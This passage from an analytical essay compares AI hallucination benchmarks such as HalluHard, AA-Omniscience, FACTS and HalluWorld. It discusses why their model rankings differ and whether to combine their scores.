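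In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rises over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because models build on their own earlier errors. On the research questions, between 4 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later. This is some direct evidence for their explanation, but it is too little copying to explain hallucination rates of 80 or 90 per cent. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because they tend to ask for more specific details. In coding, the rate falls over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming narrower. Correcting a model's first answer before asking the follow-up would show how much earlier mistakes matter, and ranking the models on their first answers alone would remove the effect of earlier mistakes from the comparison.

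The remaining explanation is that models are less likely to abstain when a long answer is expected. Consistent with this, they abstained far more on the 350 short questions than in HalluHard's conversations. But the questions were different, and the comparison with AA-Omniscience also involves different instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes the advice that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. HalluHard's legal prompt has no such advice and instructs models to give a precise citation wherever the answer relies on an authority. A model like Haiku, which abstains readily when told that it may, has little opportunity to do so in HalluHard's legal tasks.

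The evidence supports the denominator as a major cause of the reversal and largely rules out the choice of field. It can't separate the effects of long answers, required citations and follow-up questions, because HalluHard combines all three. Asking models for the same facts in short and long answers, with and without citations, could separate the effects of length and citations.

### One combined score or several

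If tests disagree this much, an obvious remedy is to combine them. Google's FACTS suite averages four tests, which cover recalling facts from training, searching the web, answering from a supplied document and answering questions about images. A combined score is harder to raise by tuning a model for one format, and random errors in the separate tests partly cancel out. It also suits someone choosing a single model for many kinds of work.

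Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises the concern that Google's own model leads Google's leaderboard. It adds that Google took precautions, such as keeping some questions private and documenting its method in detail. These make it harder to train on the test, but as with any average, somebody must still choose the tests and their weights.

The four models compared above show how much this choice can matter. If a combined score averages the HalluHard rate and the published AA-Omniscience rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first with 53 per cent and GPT-5 second with 73. Haiku's rate is 55 points lower than GPT-5's on AA-Omniscience and only 15 points higher on HalluHard, so the test with the wider gap determines their order. HalluHard would need a weight of about 79 per cent for GPT-5 to overtake Haiku. If the average instead uses the share of attempted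 answers that are wrong on AA-Omniscience, Haiku drops to last place.

Adding another test could change the order again. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference world that the test defines. The model with the lowest mean rate on its hardest settings was o3, whose PersonQA results had made headlines a year earlier. Its mean was 15.5 per cent, compared with 17.1 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and 17.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. That lead is small, and o3's rate ranged from 0 to 31 per cent across the 12 settings, so a different selection of settings could easily have put another model first.

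Averaging scores across tests does little harm when the tests rank models similarly, as the law, research and medicine tests in HalluHard do. When the rankings differ, the separate scores are more useful, because the disagreement usually reflects a difference in how the models behave. A combined score can still serve as a rough index if the separate scores appear beside it.

The University of Hong Kong scored 37 models separately on how well they avoid errors about the world and how well they avoid errors about the user's text or instructions. The combined score is roughly the average of the two. Spark 4.0 Ultra came last overall with 41 points, because it scored only 19 on facts about the world. It scored 64 on keeping to the user's text and instructions, higher than any of the three models ranked just above it, so it may well have been the best of the four at summarising documents.
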